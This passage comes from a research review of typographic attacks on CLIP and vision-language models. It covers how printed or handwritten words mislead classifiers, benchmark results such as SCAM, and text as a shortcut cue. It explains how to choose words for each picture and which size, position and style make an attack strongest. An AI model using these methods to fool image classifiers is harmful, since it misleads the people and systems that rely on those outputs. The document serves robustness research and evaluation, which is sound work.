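Lemesle and colleagues also found that CLIP had been less confident, without the word, about the photographs whose labels changed. The difference was clearest when the word was not on the list. This fits the arithmetic in the apple example, because a low probability for the top label means that another label is close behind. It also made the chihuahua's label easier to change, since CLIP had given the right breed a probability of only 17.5% before the word was added. Similarly, in one of Noever and Noever's examples, CLIP had low confidence in its label for a gymnast's horizontal bar shown at an angle, and adding the word "joystick" changed the prediction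 to "joystick".

### Whether the word's meaning matters

In people, a written word interferes more with classifying a picture when the two are close in meaning. Someone who has to name the category of a pictured dog is slowed more by the word "cat" than by the word "table". Psychologists disagree about the stage at which this happens, but most assume that written words and pictures activate the same store of concepts. If "dog" and "cat" are both active, choosing between them takes time.

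Lemesle and colleagues tested whether CLIP resembles people in this respect. They recorded the label CLIP chose for each picture, then added a printed word and checked whether the prediction changed. They measured how close each word was in meaning to the original label with Word2Vec, a set of word embeddings learned from text alone. In all four conditions, the words that changed the prediction were about as close in meaning to the original label as the words that didn't. Similarity of spelling made no difference either.

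Lemesle and colleagues then compared the image embeddings of every pair of 156 photographs, first without text and then with the same word on all of them. Without text, pictures in the same broad category, such as faces or animals, formed clusters. Adding "animal" to every picture made all the embeddings more alike but left the clusters in place, and "person" had much the same effect. Pictures with "animal" printed on them didn't move closer to plain photographs of animals in particular. The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder recognizes written words but represents them separately from the things they name.

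The linear probes of Goh and colleagues are evidence that CLIP does not represent text and objects completely separately. A probe for "piggy bank" learns from photographs of piggy banks, few of which can have had "$$$" written on them. If the text and the objects had nothing in common in the network's activations, printing "$$$" on other pictures could not have caused them to be classified as piggy banks 36% of the time. This argument is weaker for "trash", because some photographs of waste containers probably include that word.

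Both results can be true if words and objects share some features but not most of them. A classifier can respond to a small shared part, as the unit for finance shows, even if a picture of a word and a photograph of the thing are very different overall. Lemesle and colleagues' finding that meaning doesn't affect which words succeed is also limited by its use of Word2Vec, which measures how similar two words are in written English. The scores in the apple example depend instead on how similar CLIP finds the picture and the attack word. A guitar and a guitarist are related in meaning, but a photograph of a guitar on a stand may still get a low score for "guitarist". And when a word succeeds with 70 to 90% of pictures, as it did when it was on the list, there are few failures that differences in similarity could explain.

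A later experiment concerns the meaning of written words in more detail. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) tests whether two words together point to a third more clearly than either one alone. For example, a picture might contain the words "input" and "sound", which together suggest "microphone". Each picture has a control version in which the clue words are no longer intact, and subtracting the control's embedding leaves the effect of the words:

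$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{both}} = f(\text{both clues intact}) - f(\text{neither intact})$$

The test compares this difference with the corresponding differences for pictures of the word "microphone" and of competing words. Among thirteen pretrained image encoders, only the base-sized CLIP model gained significantly from both clues, so CLIP seems able to combine the meanings of words in a picture. But the target was a picture of a word, not a photograph of a microphone, so the experiment doesn't show how closely CLIP associates written words with photographs.

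### Matching words to pictures

If a printed word is more likely to change the classification when it is similar to the picture, an attacker should choose a different word for each picture. Suppose a photograph of a pear has a similarity of 0.26 with "pear", 0.23 with "apple" and 0.16 with "truck", and that printing a word on it raises the score of that word's label by 0.05 and lowers the score of "pear" by 0.02. Printing "apple" succeeds because "apple" rises to 0.28 while "pear" falls to 0.24, but printing "truck" fails because "truck" only reaches 0.21. On a photograph of a bus, "truck" would probably work better than "apple".

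An attacker who alters a single picture can use the strongest word available. Choosing words is harder for a set of pictures, because the same word on every one would be conspicuous. If each word may appear only once, the attacker must also use weak words, and a weak word reduces the attack's strength least on a picture that already resembles what the word names. To match words to pictures, the attacker can use CLIP scores between them, computed from a public model.

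This advice applies to attacks that only need to produce some wrong answer. If the attacker wants one specific label, such as "no entry", they have little choice of word, and success depends on the picture and on how the word looks.

### Size, color, position and font

The clearest measurements of how appearance matters come from a related kind of model. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed wrong answers on photographs and put multiple-choice questions to LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two language models that receive pictures through a vision encoder. They varied one property of the printed word at a time:

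- font size, from 3 to 15 pixels
- opacity, from nearly transparent to solid
- color, with 24 shades
- position, with 16 places in a four-by-four grid

Larger and more opaque letters reduced object recognition accuracy more, but even letters 6 pixels high lowered it by 11%, and letters at 20% opacity lowered it by 16.6%. The word reduced accuracy in every position and every color. Large, opaque white text a little above and to the left of the center reduced it the most.

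LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, but its language model receives the vectors of individual patches, so these figures don't necessarily apply to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The trend with size also appears in zero-shot classification. In *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of objects with handwritten notes, accuracy averaged over 99 models falls as the note takes up more of the photograph.

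A larger word can also be less legible, as the Stroop pictures with overflowing letters showed. In single examples, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of wording. Noever and Noever put a small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T, which lowered CLIP's confidence but left the prediction unchanged, while larger overlays of "mountain bike" and "oxcart" changed the prediction. They attribute the difference to size, but the larger words were also exact ImageNet labels, which "bike" is not.

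The examples suggest that ordinary changes of typeface hardly matter. Capitals and decorated letters worked about as well as plain ones on the Model T. A font stops working when its letters look like something else. CLIP classified the word "alphabet" as a spider web when the letters were made of cobwebs, and it stopped recognizing the word "maze" as the letters came to look like one. Color mattered in one case, where "meat loaf" changed the prediction in black letters but not in red.

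Other text in the picture can also keep an added word from changing the classification. Noever and Noever printed "meat loaf" on an empty crossword grid, and CLIP classified the picture as meat loaf. When the background contained many words, the attack worked only with larger letters. On a keyboard, the words "space bar" lost their effect once they had the same font, color and spacing as the letters on the keys. A word apparently has to stand out from the surrounding text, much as it does from the background in the Stroop pictures.

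Spelling mistakes gave less consistent results. A misspelled label still misled CLIP about a picture of a golf ball, but in another example, changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP classify the image by the object instead of the text. Both outcomes are plausible if the encoder recognizes words partly from their general shape, since a small error may or may not bring the string closer to another word.

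Repetition is not necessary. Goh and colleagues always used eight copies, but Lemesle and colleagues and Hufe and colleagues each succeeded with one. It is unclear whether eight copies work better than one, because the experiments also differ in their models, word sizes and label lists. Using several copies does have a practical advantage, since the others remain if one is hidden or cropped out.

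### Comparison with adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a sticker with a pattern that makes a network output a particular label, such as "toaster", whatever object the sticker is beside. To design one, an attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score for "toaster" across many pictures and positions. These adjustments rely on gradients, so the attacker usually needs the weights of the target model or a similar one.

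Goh and colleagues describe the success rates of their typographic attacks, which reach 97%, as competitive with those in the original work on patches, though that work used a different network, so the comparison is rough. The clearer difference is practical: a typographic attack needs no gradients, access to the model or computer. They remark that even six-year-olds could carry one out. OpenAI stresses that typographic and patch attacks both work on real objects, not only on altered image files.

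Patches are more flexible in other ways. An attacker can design one for any label the network can assign, including labels that no short word describes well, and the network doesn't need to be able to read. People who see a patch may also be unable to tell which answer the attacker wants, whereas a written word makes this obvious.

Lettering can still mislead a network that lacks CLIP's reading ability, but the network doesn't choose the label that the word names. Noever and Noever gave the same pictures to ResNeXt, a network trained only to classify images. For a drawing of the word "spider", it chose labels such as "sunglass" and "loupe" with low confidence, apparently because of the round shapes in the letters.

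## How much models differ in vulnerability

Most of the measurements so far come from a few encoders, many of them OpenAI's. In *SCAM*, Justus Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive models on the same photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes. The models' accuracy ranged from 32% to 92%.

### Three versions of each scene

Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with nine different phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase on it. Some notes have everyday words such as "knife" and "lemon", and others have traffic terms such as "no left turn". The set covers 660 objects and 206 attack words.

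Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every photograph. In NoSCAM, they used the note's color to paint over the word. In SynthSCAM, they put the same word back in a printed font, in the color of the original ink. All three versions include the note, so a difference in accuracy between them can't come from the paper or from what it hides. Experiments that print words directly on the object lack this control, and in those, meaningless letters alone changed about 18% of predictions.

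They also padded every picture to a square, which keeps CLIP's preprocessing from cropping out the note but makes the writing slightly smaller in the final input.

### A choice between two labels

For each picture, the model chooses between two labels, the object label and the attack word. It is right when $s_o > s_w$, where $s_o$ is the picture's similarity to the object label and $s_w$ is its similarity to the attack word. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores well below that usually chooses the word on the note.

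NoSCAM, in which the writing is covered, is a very easy test because the model only has to tell a clock from, say, a taxi. Most models score 97% or more on it, even if they do poorly on harder tests, so high scores are weak evidence of how well a model recognizes objects in general.

Adding more labels to the original two could only lower accuracy on the attacked pictures. If the attack word scores higher than the object label, it still does so among a thousand labels, and one of the added labels may score higher than both. The drop caused by the writing could be larger or smaller with a longer list, since accuracy on the clean pictures would also fall.

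### The spread across models

The table gives percentage accuracy for three of the models:

| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI (Google) | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

Across all 99 models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and print by 36. These averages include 13 models trained on the small and medium pools of DataComp. Those models scored only 73 to 91% with the writing covered, and handwriting hardly changed their results. Without them, handwriting lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average.

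OpenAI's nine encoders lost between 36 and 67 points of accuracy. Eight of them chose the attack word more often than the object. The exception, ViT-B/32, chose the object 60.8% of the time. Results for OpenAI's models therefore overstate how vulnerable a typical CLIP model is.

### Training data

Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten training sets for the same architecture, ViT-B/16. The models' full names also state how much training each one received, which the comparison didn't hold constant:

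| Training pairs | Pairs seen in training | Accuracy, handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp pool, captions that match ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 91.8% |
| DataComp pool, pictures that resemble ImageNet's | 1 billion | 91.0% |
| DataComp pool, basic filter | 1 billion | 90.1% |
| DataComp pool, no filter | 1 billion | 88.7% |
| DataComp's own selection | 1 billion | 80.1% |
| DataComp pool, LAION's filter | 1 billion | 79.2% |
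| DataComp pool, high CLIP scores | 1 billion | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 13 billion | 69.0% |
| DataComp's own selection, larger pool | 13 billion | 68.4% |

The first seven models saw the same number of pairs, so the difference of 20.6 points among them comes from which pairs they saw. The least robust of the seven was trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had scored highly. OpenAI's model itself scores only 40.1% on the handwritten notes, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that filtering with it passes on its weakness. This fits the evidence that CLIP scores favor pairs whose captions repeat printed text. The filter had a similar effect on a larger model with more training, a ViT-L/14 that scored 74.7% when trained on the largest DataComp pool without filtering and 57.6% when trained on the pairs with high CLIP scores.

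The amount of training seems to matter too. With DataComp's own selection, accuracy fell from 80.1% for the smaller pool to 68.4% for the larger one. Two ViT-g/14 models were trained on the same data, LAION-2B. The one that saw 12 billion pairs scored 69.3%, and the one that saw 34 billion scored 61.9%. The second model was also trained with larger batches, so the extra pairs may not account for the whole difference.

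### Weaker readers or weaker models

The robust models may simply have learned less, which is probably true of the 13 weakest. The unfiltered medium-pool model scored 88.1% with the handwriting on the notes covered and 89.8% with it visible, so the model seems to get almost no information from the handwriting.

The unfiltered model in the table above is harder to explain. Lin and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 45.9% for what appears to be the same model, against 63.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so it is weaker in general. But it did slightly better than OpenAI's model in Lin and colleagues' typed-word test, so it doesn't seem to be worse at reading text.

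That test may be a poor measure of reading, though. Handwritten or printed notes don't mislead the unfiltered medium-pool model, yet it still had an average similarity of 0.268, against 0.317 for OpenAI's. Much of the similarity may be a baseline that any picture of a word gets when paired with any short text.

SigLIP is the best evidence that a robust model can also be accurate. The large SigLIP model with 256-pixel input scored 86.5% on the handwritten notes, more than twice the score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and large SigLIP models also do better on ImageNet. SigLIP could still be worse at reading text. One way to check is to give all 99 models the same reading test, such as IIIT5K with a fixed list of words, and compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy. If the models that read better lost more accuracy on SCAM, weak reading would explain much of the robustness.

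SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its loss and its training data. Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing models trained on the same multilingual captions, and found averages of 75.8% for SigLIP and 69.0% for CLIP. Each average covers only two models, and most of the difference comes from the large ones (73.9% for SigLIP and 61.4% for CLIP), while the base-sized models differed by one point.

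A multilingual SigLIP ViT-B/16 scored 89.7%, almost nine points more than the standard version at the same resolution. All the notes are in English, and a model trained on more languages may have learned a weaker link between English words and labels. Testing the same photographs with notes in French or Japanese would show whether the multilingual model is more robust in general.

Two models that read text equally well could also differ in how much a word in the image affects the embedding. The attention heads that Hufe and colleagues linked to text may have more influence in some models than in others.

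### Patch size, resolution and model size

*SCAM* reports that models with smaller patches are generally more vulnerable. For this, Westerhoff and colleagues compared six models trained on LAION-2B, but the only one with 32-pixel patches is also among the two smallest. Their full results allow a better comparison, between base-sized models that differ mainly in patch size:

| Training data | ViT-B/32, handwritten | ViT-B/16, handwritten |
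|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9% | 60.8% |
| DataComp, largest pool | 79.3% | 68.4% |

The model with larger patches did better in five of the six pairs, by 6 to 21 points, as expected if large patches make small handwriting harder to read. In the LAION-400M pair, the model with smaller patches did better, and it isn't clear why.

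Higher resolution also divides the note into more patches, but its effect is less consistent. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% when the input grew from 224 to 336 pixels, while SigLIP ViT-B/16 rose from 81.4% at 224 pixels to 85.7% at 512. In CLIPA, a family trained with a version of CLIP's method that uses less compute, the large model improved by two points and two bigger models each lost about four. More pixels make both the object and the word clearer, so they could favor either label.

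Across the 99 models, size had no noticeable relation to accuracy on the handwritten notes. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), the source of the PAINT photographs, reports that larger CLIP models are more susceptible. Patch size may explain the disagreement, because OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 also has smaller patches than its ViT-B/32. On the PAINT photographs, SCAM reports accuracies of 52.7% for ViT-B/32, 33.6% for ViT-B/16 and 40.0% for ViT-L/14. Accuracy falls from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, but doesn't fall further with the larger ViT-L/14, whose patches are close in size to ViT-B/16's. Among the LAION-2B models with 14-pixel patches, the three smaller ones scored 62 to 63%, and the largest, ViT-bigG, scored 70.9%.

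Westerhoff and colleagues also found that OpenAI's vision transformers did better on average than its ResNets, 43.6% against 35.8%. Most of that difference comes from ViT-B/32, without which the vision transformers average 37.9%.

### Print and handwriting

Printed words are much easier to add to pictures than handwritten notes are to photograph, so most studies use print. SCAM can test whether the two give the same results, because the same word is on the same note in both versions. For models with over 90% accuracy on NoSCAM, the average numbers of pictures are:

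| | Print fails | Print succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting fails | 648 | 154 |
| Handwriting succeeds | 18 | 341 |

The handwritten and printed attacks have the same result on 989 of 1,161 pictures, or 85% (the total is one short because of rounding). Handwriting succeeds on 31% of pictures and print on 43%. If these successes were independent, the attacks would agree on only about 53% of pictures. The higher agreement reflects what the versions share, such as the word, the object and the size of the note.

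But when print and handwriting disagree, print is usually the one that succeeds. Print succeeds on 95% of the pictures where handwriting does, while handwriting fails on almost a third of the pictures where print succeeds. Westerhoff and colleagues describe printed attacks as just as effective as handwritten ones, which understates this difference. Print is a reasonable substitute for handwriting when testing which pictures and models are vulnerable, but it overestimates how often a handwritten note would work.

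The likeliest reason is that handwriting is harder to read. In OpenAI's vision transformers, the gap between print and handwriting shrinks as the number of patches grows:

| OpenAI model | Patches | Handwritten | Printed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 60.8% | 33.6% | 27.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 39.7% | 20.2% | 19.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 40.1% | 26.6% | 13.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 576 | 33.9% | 26.4% | 7.4 |

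We would expect this pattern if a coarse grid can still capture clean type but loses irregular letters. Print is also far more common than handwriting in web pictures, so the models were trained on more of it. The printed and handwritten words may also differ in size or thickness. One could separate these explanations by reprinting the words in a font that imitates handwriting, with letters of the same height and thickness as the Roboto ones. If the gap remained, the shapes of the letters would be responsible.

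### OpenAI's models and OpenCLIP

In the typed-word test by Lin and colleagues, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 matched words more strongly than OpenAI's. But on SCAM, OpenAI's model was more vulnerable, with 60.8% accuracy against 74.7% for OpenCLIP's.

Handwriting can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model also does worse on the printed notes (33.6% against 56.2%). Part of the explanation may be that the two models' similarities aren't directly comparable. A retrieval test avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the similarities within one model. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, ran such a test on pictures of typed words. CLIP ranked the right text first for 76% of the pictures with 20,000 real words and 62% with 20,000 nonsense strings, so it can recognize letters even when they don't form a real word. Running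 the test on both ViT-B/32 models would show which one reads text better.

The typed-word test also leaves out competition from an object. On SCAM, the model chooses the attack word only if

$$\underbrace{(s_o - s_w)_{\text{clean}} - (s_o - s_w)_{\text{note}}}_{\text{shift caused by the writing}} \;>\; \underbrace{(s_o - s_w)_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{lead of the object}}$$

For example, suppose the object's label leads by 0.10 in one model and by 0.06 in another. If writing reduces the lead by 0.09 in the first model and by 0.08 in the second, only the second model's prediction changes. OpenCLIP could therefore react more strongly to text and still be more robust, if it also matches objects more strongly with their labels. This would be easy to check, since NoSCAM and SCAM provide the pictures needed to compute both the lead and the reduction for each model.

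OpenAI's unpublished training data could also explain its models' weakness. MetaCLIP tests this indirectly, because Meta reconstructed OpenAI's method of selecting pairs. With 400 million pairs, MetaCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 58.7% on the handwritten notes, against 39.7% for OpenAI's and 68.9% for the one trained on LAION-400M. The ViT-L/14 scores were similar (57.7%, 40.1% and 66.8%). The selection method might therefore account for about a third of the gap between OpenAI and LAION in these two sizes. It doesn't help explain the gap for ViT-B/32, where MetaCLIP did better than LAION-400M.

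### Earlier sets of photographs

Three smaller collections of objects with handwritten notes preceded SCAM, and each came with a proposed defence:

| Set | Photographs | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

For an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about ±9 points with 110 photographs, ±7 with 180, and ±3 with the two larger sets. Differences of a few points between models on PAINT are therefore weak evidence that the models differ in vulnerability.

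Materzyńska and colleagues used only eight attack words, so one unusually effective word can affect a large part of their result. CLIP scored 49.4% on their photographs. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) lists 171 photographs of 19 objects in this set, rather than 180 of 20. Both counts come to nine photographs per object, which may be eight with a note and one without. If so, a ninth of the set contains no attack, and CLIP's accuracy on the attacked photographs is slightly lower than 49.4%.

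Azuma and Matsui created RTA-100 because the two existing sets were too small. They used a list of labels containing the names of all the objects and all the words on the notes. With this list, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 averaged 46.8% over the three earlier sets, compared with 52.7% on PAINT and 51.4% on RTA-100 in SCAM's two-label test. The longer list is harder, as expected, but apparently only slightly.

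Models that are vulnerable on one dataset tend to be vulnerable on the others. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels scored 33.9% on SCAM, 33.6% on PAINT and 39.9% on RTA-100, while SigLIP ViT-B/16 scored 81.4%, 82.7% and 78.1%. SCAM's main advantage is that it includes a matching clean version of every scene, which lets researchers separate errors caused by the writing from errors the model would have made anyway.

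### Models that answer in text

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve large vision-language models such as LLaVA. They asked each model what the picture shows, with the object and the attack word as options (a) and (b).

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
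| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |

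Printed attacks were no more effective than handwritten ones against most of these models. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models were by far the most robust in their families, although all the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. Size doesn't reliably predict robustness across families, since Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

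Larger versions of LLaVA also read better. On OCRBench, a test of text recognition, a 7-billion-parameter version scored 532 and the 34-billion version 574. So these models don't have to read poorly to be robust.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA with a more robust encoder, but this didn't make LLaVA more robust. With the writing on the handwritten notes covered, the new version's accuracy was 89.7% and the original's was 97.2%. With the writing visible, accuracy fell to 45.5% and 54.7%, drops of 44.2 and 42.5 percentage points.

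GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer recent models. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four others on SCAM and on two kinds of attack that fit the text to the picture. SceneTAP plans both the words and their position to suit the scene. In self-generated attacks, a vision-language model writes misleading text for the particular picture. The table gives accuracy without any defence:

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated |
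|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-4.1 mini makes almost no errors on SCAM but gets nearly half the self-generated attacks wrong. A high score on SCAM thus means that a model can resist one unrelated word on a note. This is now easy for the best models, but text chosen for the picture can still mislead them. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found that misleading text also affects newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, when they judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated.

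## Text as evidence in ordinary classification

Many of the images a classifier sees contain writing, but few contain a misleading note. In unaltered images, the writing is often the best clue to what they show. For example, a milk carton and a juice carton can have the same shape and size and differ only in what is printed on them.

The value of a word as evidence depends on how often it appears with each label. For two labels $A$ and $B$ and a visible word $w$,

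$$\frac{P(A \mid w)}{P(B \mid w)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid B)}$$

Here $P(w \mid A)$ is the share of pictures of $A$ in which the word is visible. Suppose the word "bakery" is visible in 40% of photographs of bakeries and in 1% of photographs of cafés. Seeing the word multiplies the odds that a photograph shows a bakery rather than a café by 40. The name "Emma" is about as common on handbags as on backpacks, so its factor is close to 1 and seeing it should barely change the odds.

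How strongly a written word indicates a label also depends on the collection. A box maker's watermark on its product photographs can be strong evidence of a cardboard box in one collection and no evidence in another. CLIP cannot adjust to this, because training has fixed how strongly a written word moves the embedding towards each label. Reading text helps when the words match the labels as they did in the training captions.

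### Packages, logos and signs

Stanislav Fort put handwritten stickers with the correct category name on the images in CIFAR-10, a test set with ten categories such as deer. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary. Real photographs seldom carry their exact label, so this is an upper limit on how much reading text can help classification.

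Logos are a more ordinary case. Noever and Noever gave CLIP several versions of the Hawaiian Airlines logo, which shows a woman with a flower in her hair. When the logo included the company's name, CLIP chose "plane", although the logo contains no aircraft. Without the name, CLIP recognised neither the airline nor the flower. *Image-Text Pre-Training for Logo Recognition* (2023) trained an image encoder on product pictures and their titles from an online shop, which clearly improved its recognition of logos that contain text. Shop titles usually include the brand, so an encoder trained on them benefits from reading the brand name in the picture.

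Identifying a packaged product can be entirely a matter of reading its label. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) describes a system for recognising cheeses in pictures from the web. Its designers wanted it to recognise the cheese itself, so they removed every picture of a wrapped cheese, because the label would have revealed the answer. A supermarket checkout system, however, should read the wrapper, since two varieties of the same product may differ in little else.

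### Memes

The meaning of a meme often depends on the combination of its words and picture. The Hateful Memes collection includes harmless versions of hateful memes that change only the picture or only the text. For example, a remark about how someone smells is an insult next to a picture of a skunk but a compliment next to a rose. A classifier that uses only the text or only the picture cannot tell such pairs apart.

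Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, built a classifier for this purpose on top of CLIP. The picture goes through the image encoder, and the meme's text, already typed out, goes through the text encoder. Two small trained layers turn the results into vectors $p_i$ and $p_t$ with 1,024 numbers each. The system then multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

$$R = p_i\, p_t^{\top}$$

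This gives about a million products, each of which can represent a combination such as "skunk in the picture and smell in the text". A lighter version keeps only the 1,024 products of matching entries. A small network then classifies the meme as hateful or not.

The lighter version reached an area under the ROC curve of 85.8 on the test memes. Placing the two vectors side by side, without multiplying them, gave at most 83.8, and people scored 82.65. On a collection of propaganda memes, the full set of products gained only about 1.5 points over the side-by-side version, and the lighter version gained nothing in most settings. The benefit of multiplication therefore seems to depend on how closely the words in a collection's memes relate to the pictures.

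These scores don't measure how well CLIP reads text in images, because the text encoder receives the words as typed text. A comparison on the 500 development memes is more informative. A BERT language model given only the text scored 65.1, and a classifier on features from an ordinary image network scored 52.3, barely above guessing. CLIP's image encoder alone scored 77.3, a result Radford and colleagues had already reported with a linear probe. Placing the image and typed-text features side by side raised the score to 79.0, and multiplying them raised it to 82.6. The image encoder had apparently captured much of the useful text already, though the systems differ in input resolution and the set is small.

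### Watermarks on cardboard boxes

The best-known accidental cue in ImageNet is a Chinese watermark across the middle of many training pictures in the category "carton". It names a box factory or someone to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that networks trained on ImageNet use the watermark to recognise cartons. No carton picture in the validation set has the watermark, so relying on it does not raise the benchmark score. ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of those pictures correctly, against 76% for all categories.

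The effect was measured by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with boxes.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark, all pictures | Change with watermark, carton pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
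| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The CLIP models never trained on ImageNet's labels, yet the watermark helped them classify cartons too. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION and suggest that the link between the two comes from that dataset. The evidence is thin, because each category has only 50 validation images, so a gain of 12 percentage points is six images.

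The carton shortcut is also unlikely to explain most of CLIP's overall accuracy loss of about four points. The watermark raised the average probability of "carton" over all pictures by only 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points in the three CLIP models, compared with 7.56 points in ResNet-50, which must have mistaken many other things for boxes. Another cause, such as the characters covering the middle of the picture, is more likely.

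A network can use this shortcut without reading the text. Networks responded to the watermark even when its content differed from the watermarks in the training pictures. Goh and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models could recognise writing as Chinese but not understand it.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other affected categories in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They added seven random characters to 998 pictures and checked which categories' scores separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. For Latin letters, Hindi letters and digits, the most sensitive categories were ones that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For Chinese characters, the most sensitive categories included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, an older network, up to 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to Chinese characters.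 The study did not test CLIP, so it is unknown how many of these links CLIP shares.

Some carton pictures also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that networks are unlikely to use these, because the usual preprocessing crops out the corners. A developer who instead pads pictures to a square to keep all of the writing also keeps these marks.

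### Logos on trucks and labels on X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for cases in which CLIP is right for the wrong reasons. They began with the similarity between two pictures $x$ and $x'$, which is a sum over the entries of their feature vectors:

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces each entry $\Phi_k$ back to the parts of the picture that produced it. Doing this for two pictures and multiplying the results gives a score for every pair of regions, and the highest-scoring pairs contribute most to the pictures' similarity. When CLIP compared two photographs of garbage trucks, those regions were the same text logo in the lower left corner of each. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on pictures without captions, relied on the trucks instead.

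Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van from ImageNet, using features from ResNet-50 versions of each model. They tested the classifiers on the original pictures and again with the logo on every picture, so that it no longer pointed to one category:

| Features | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
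| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

For the second row, removing the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text eliminated almost the entire loss. These classifiers were trained on labelled pictures, so they could learn the link between logo and garbage truck from ImageNet itself. A zero-shot classifier could have learned such a link only from web captions, so the 4.5-point figure may not apply to it.

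Average accuracy can hide this kind of error. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. All the positive X-rays came from one source and most of the negative ones from another. Balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but the classifier wrongly flagged ten of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) that came from the same source as the positive ones. The similarity analysis pointed to printed annotations shared by the positive X-rays.

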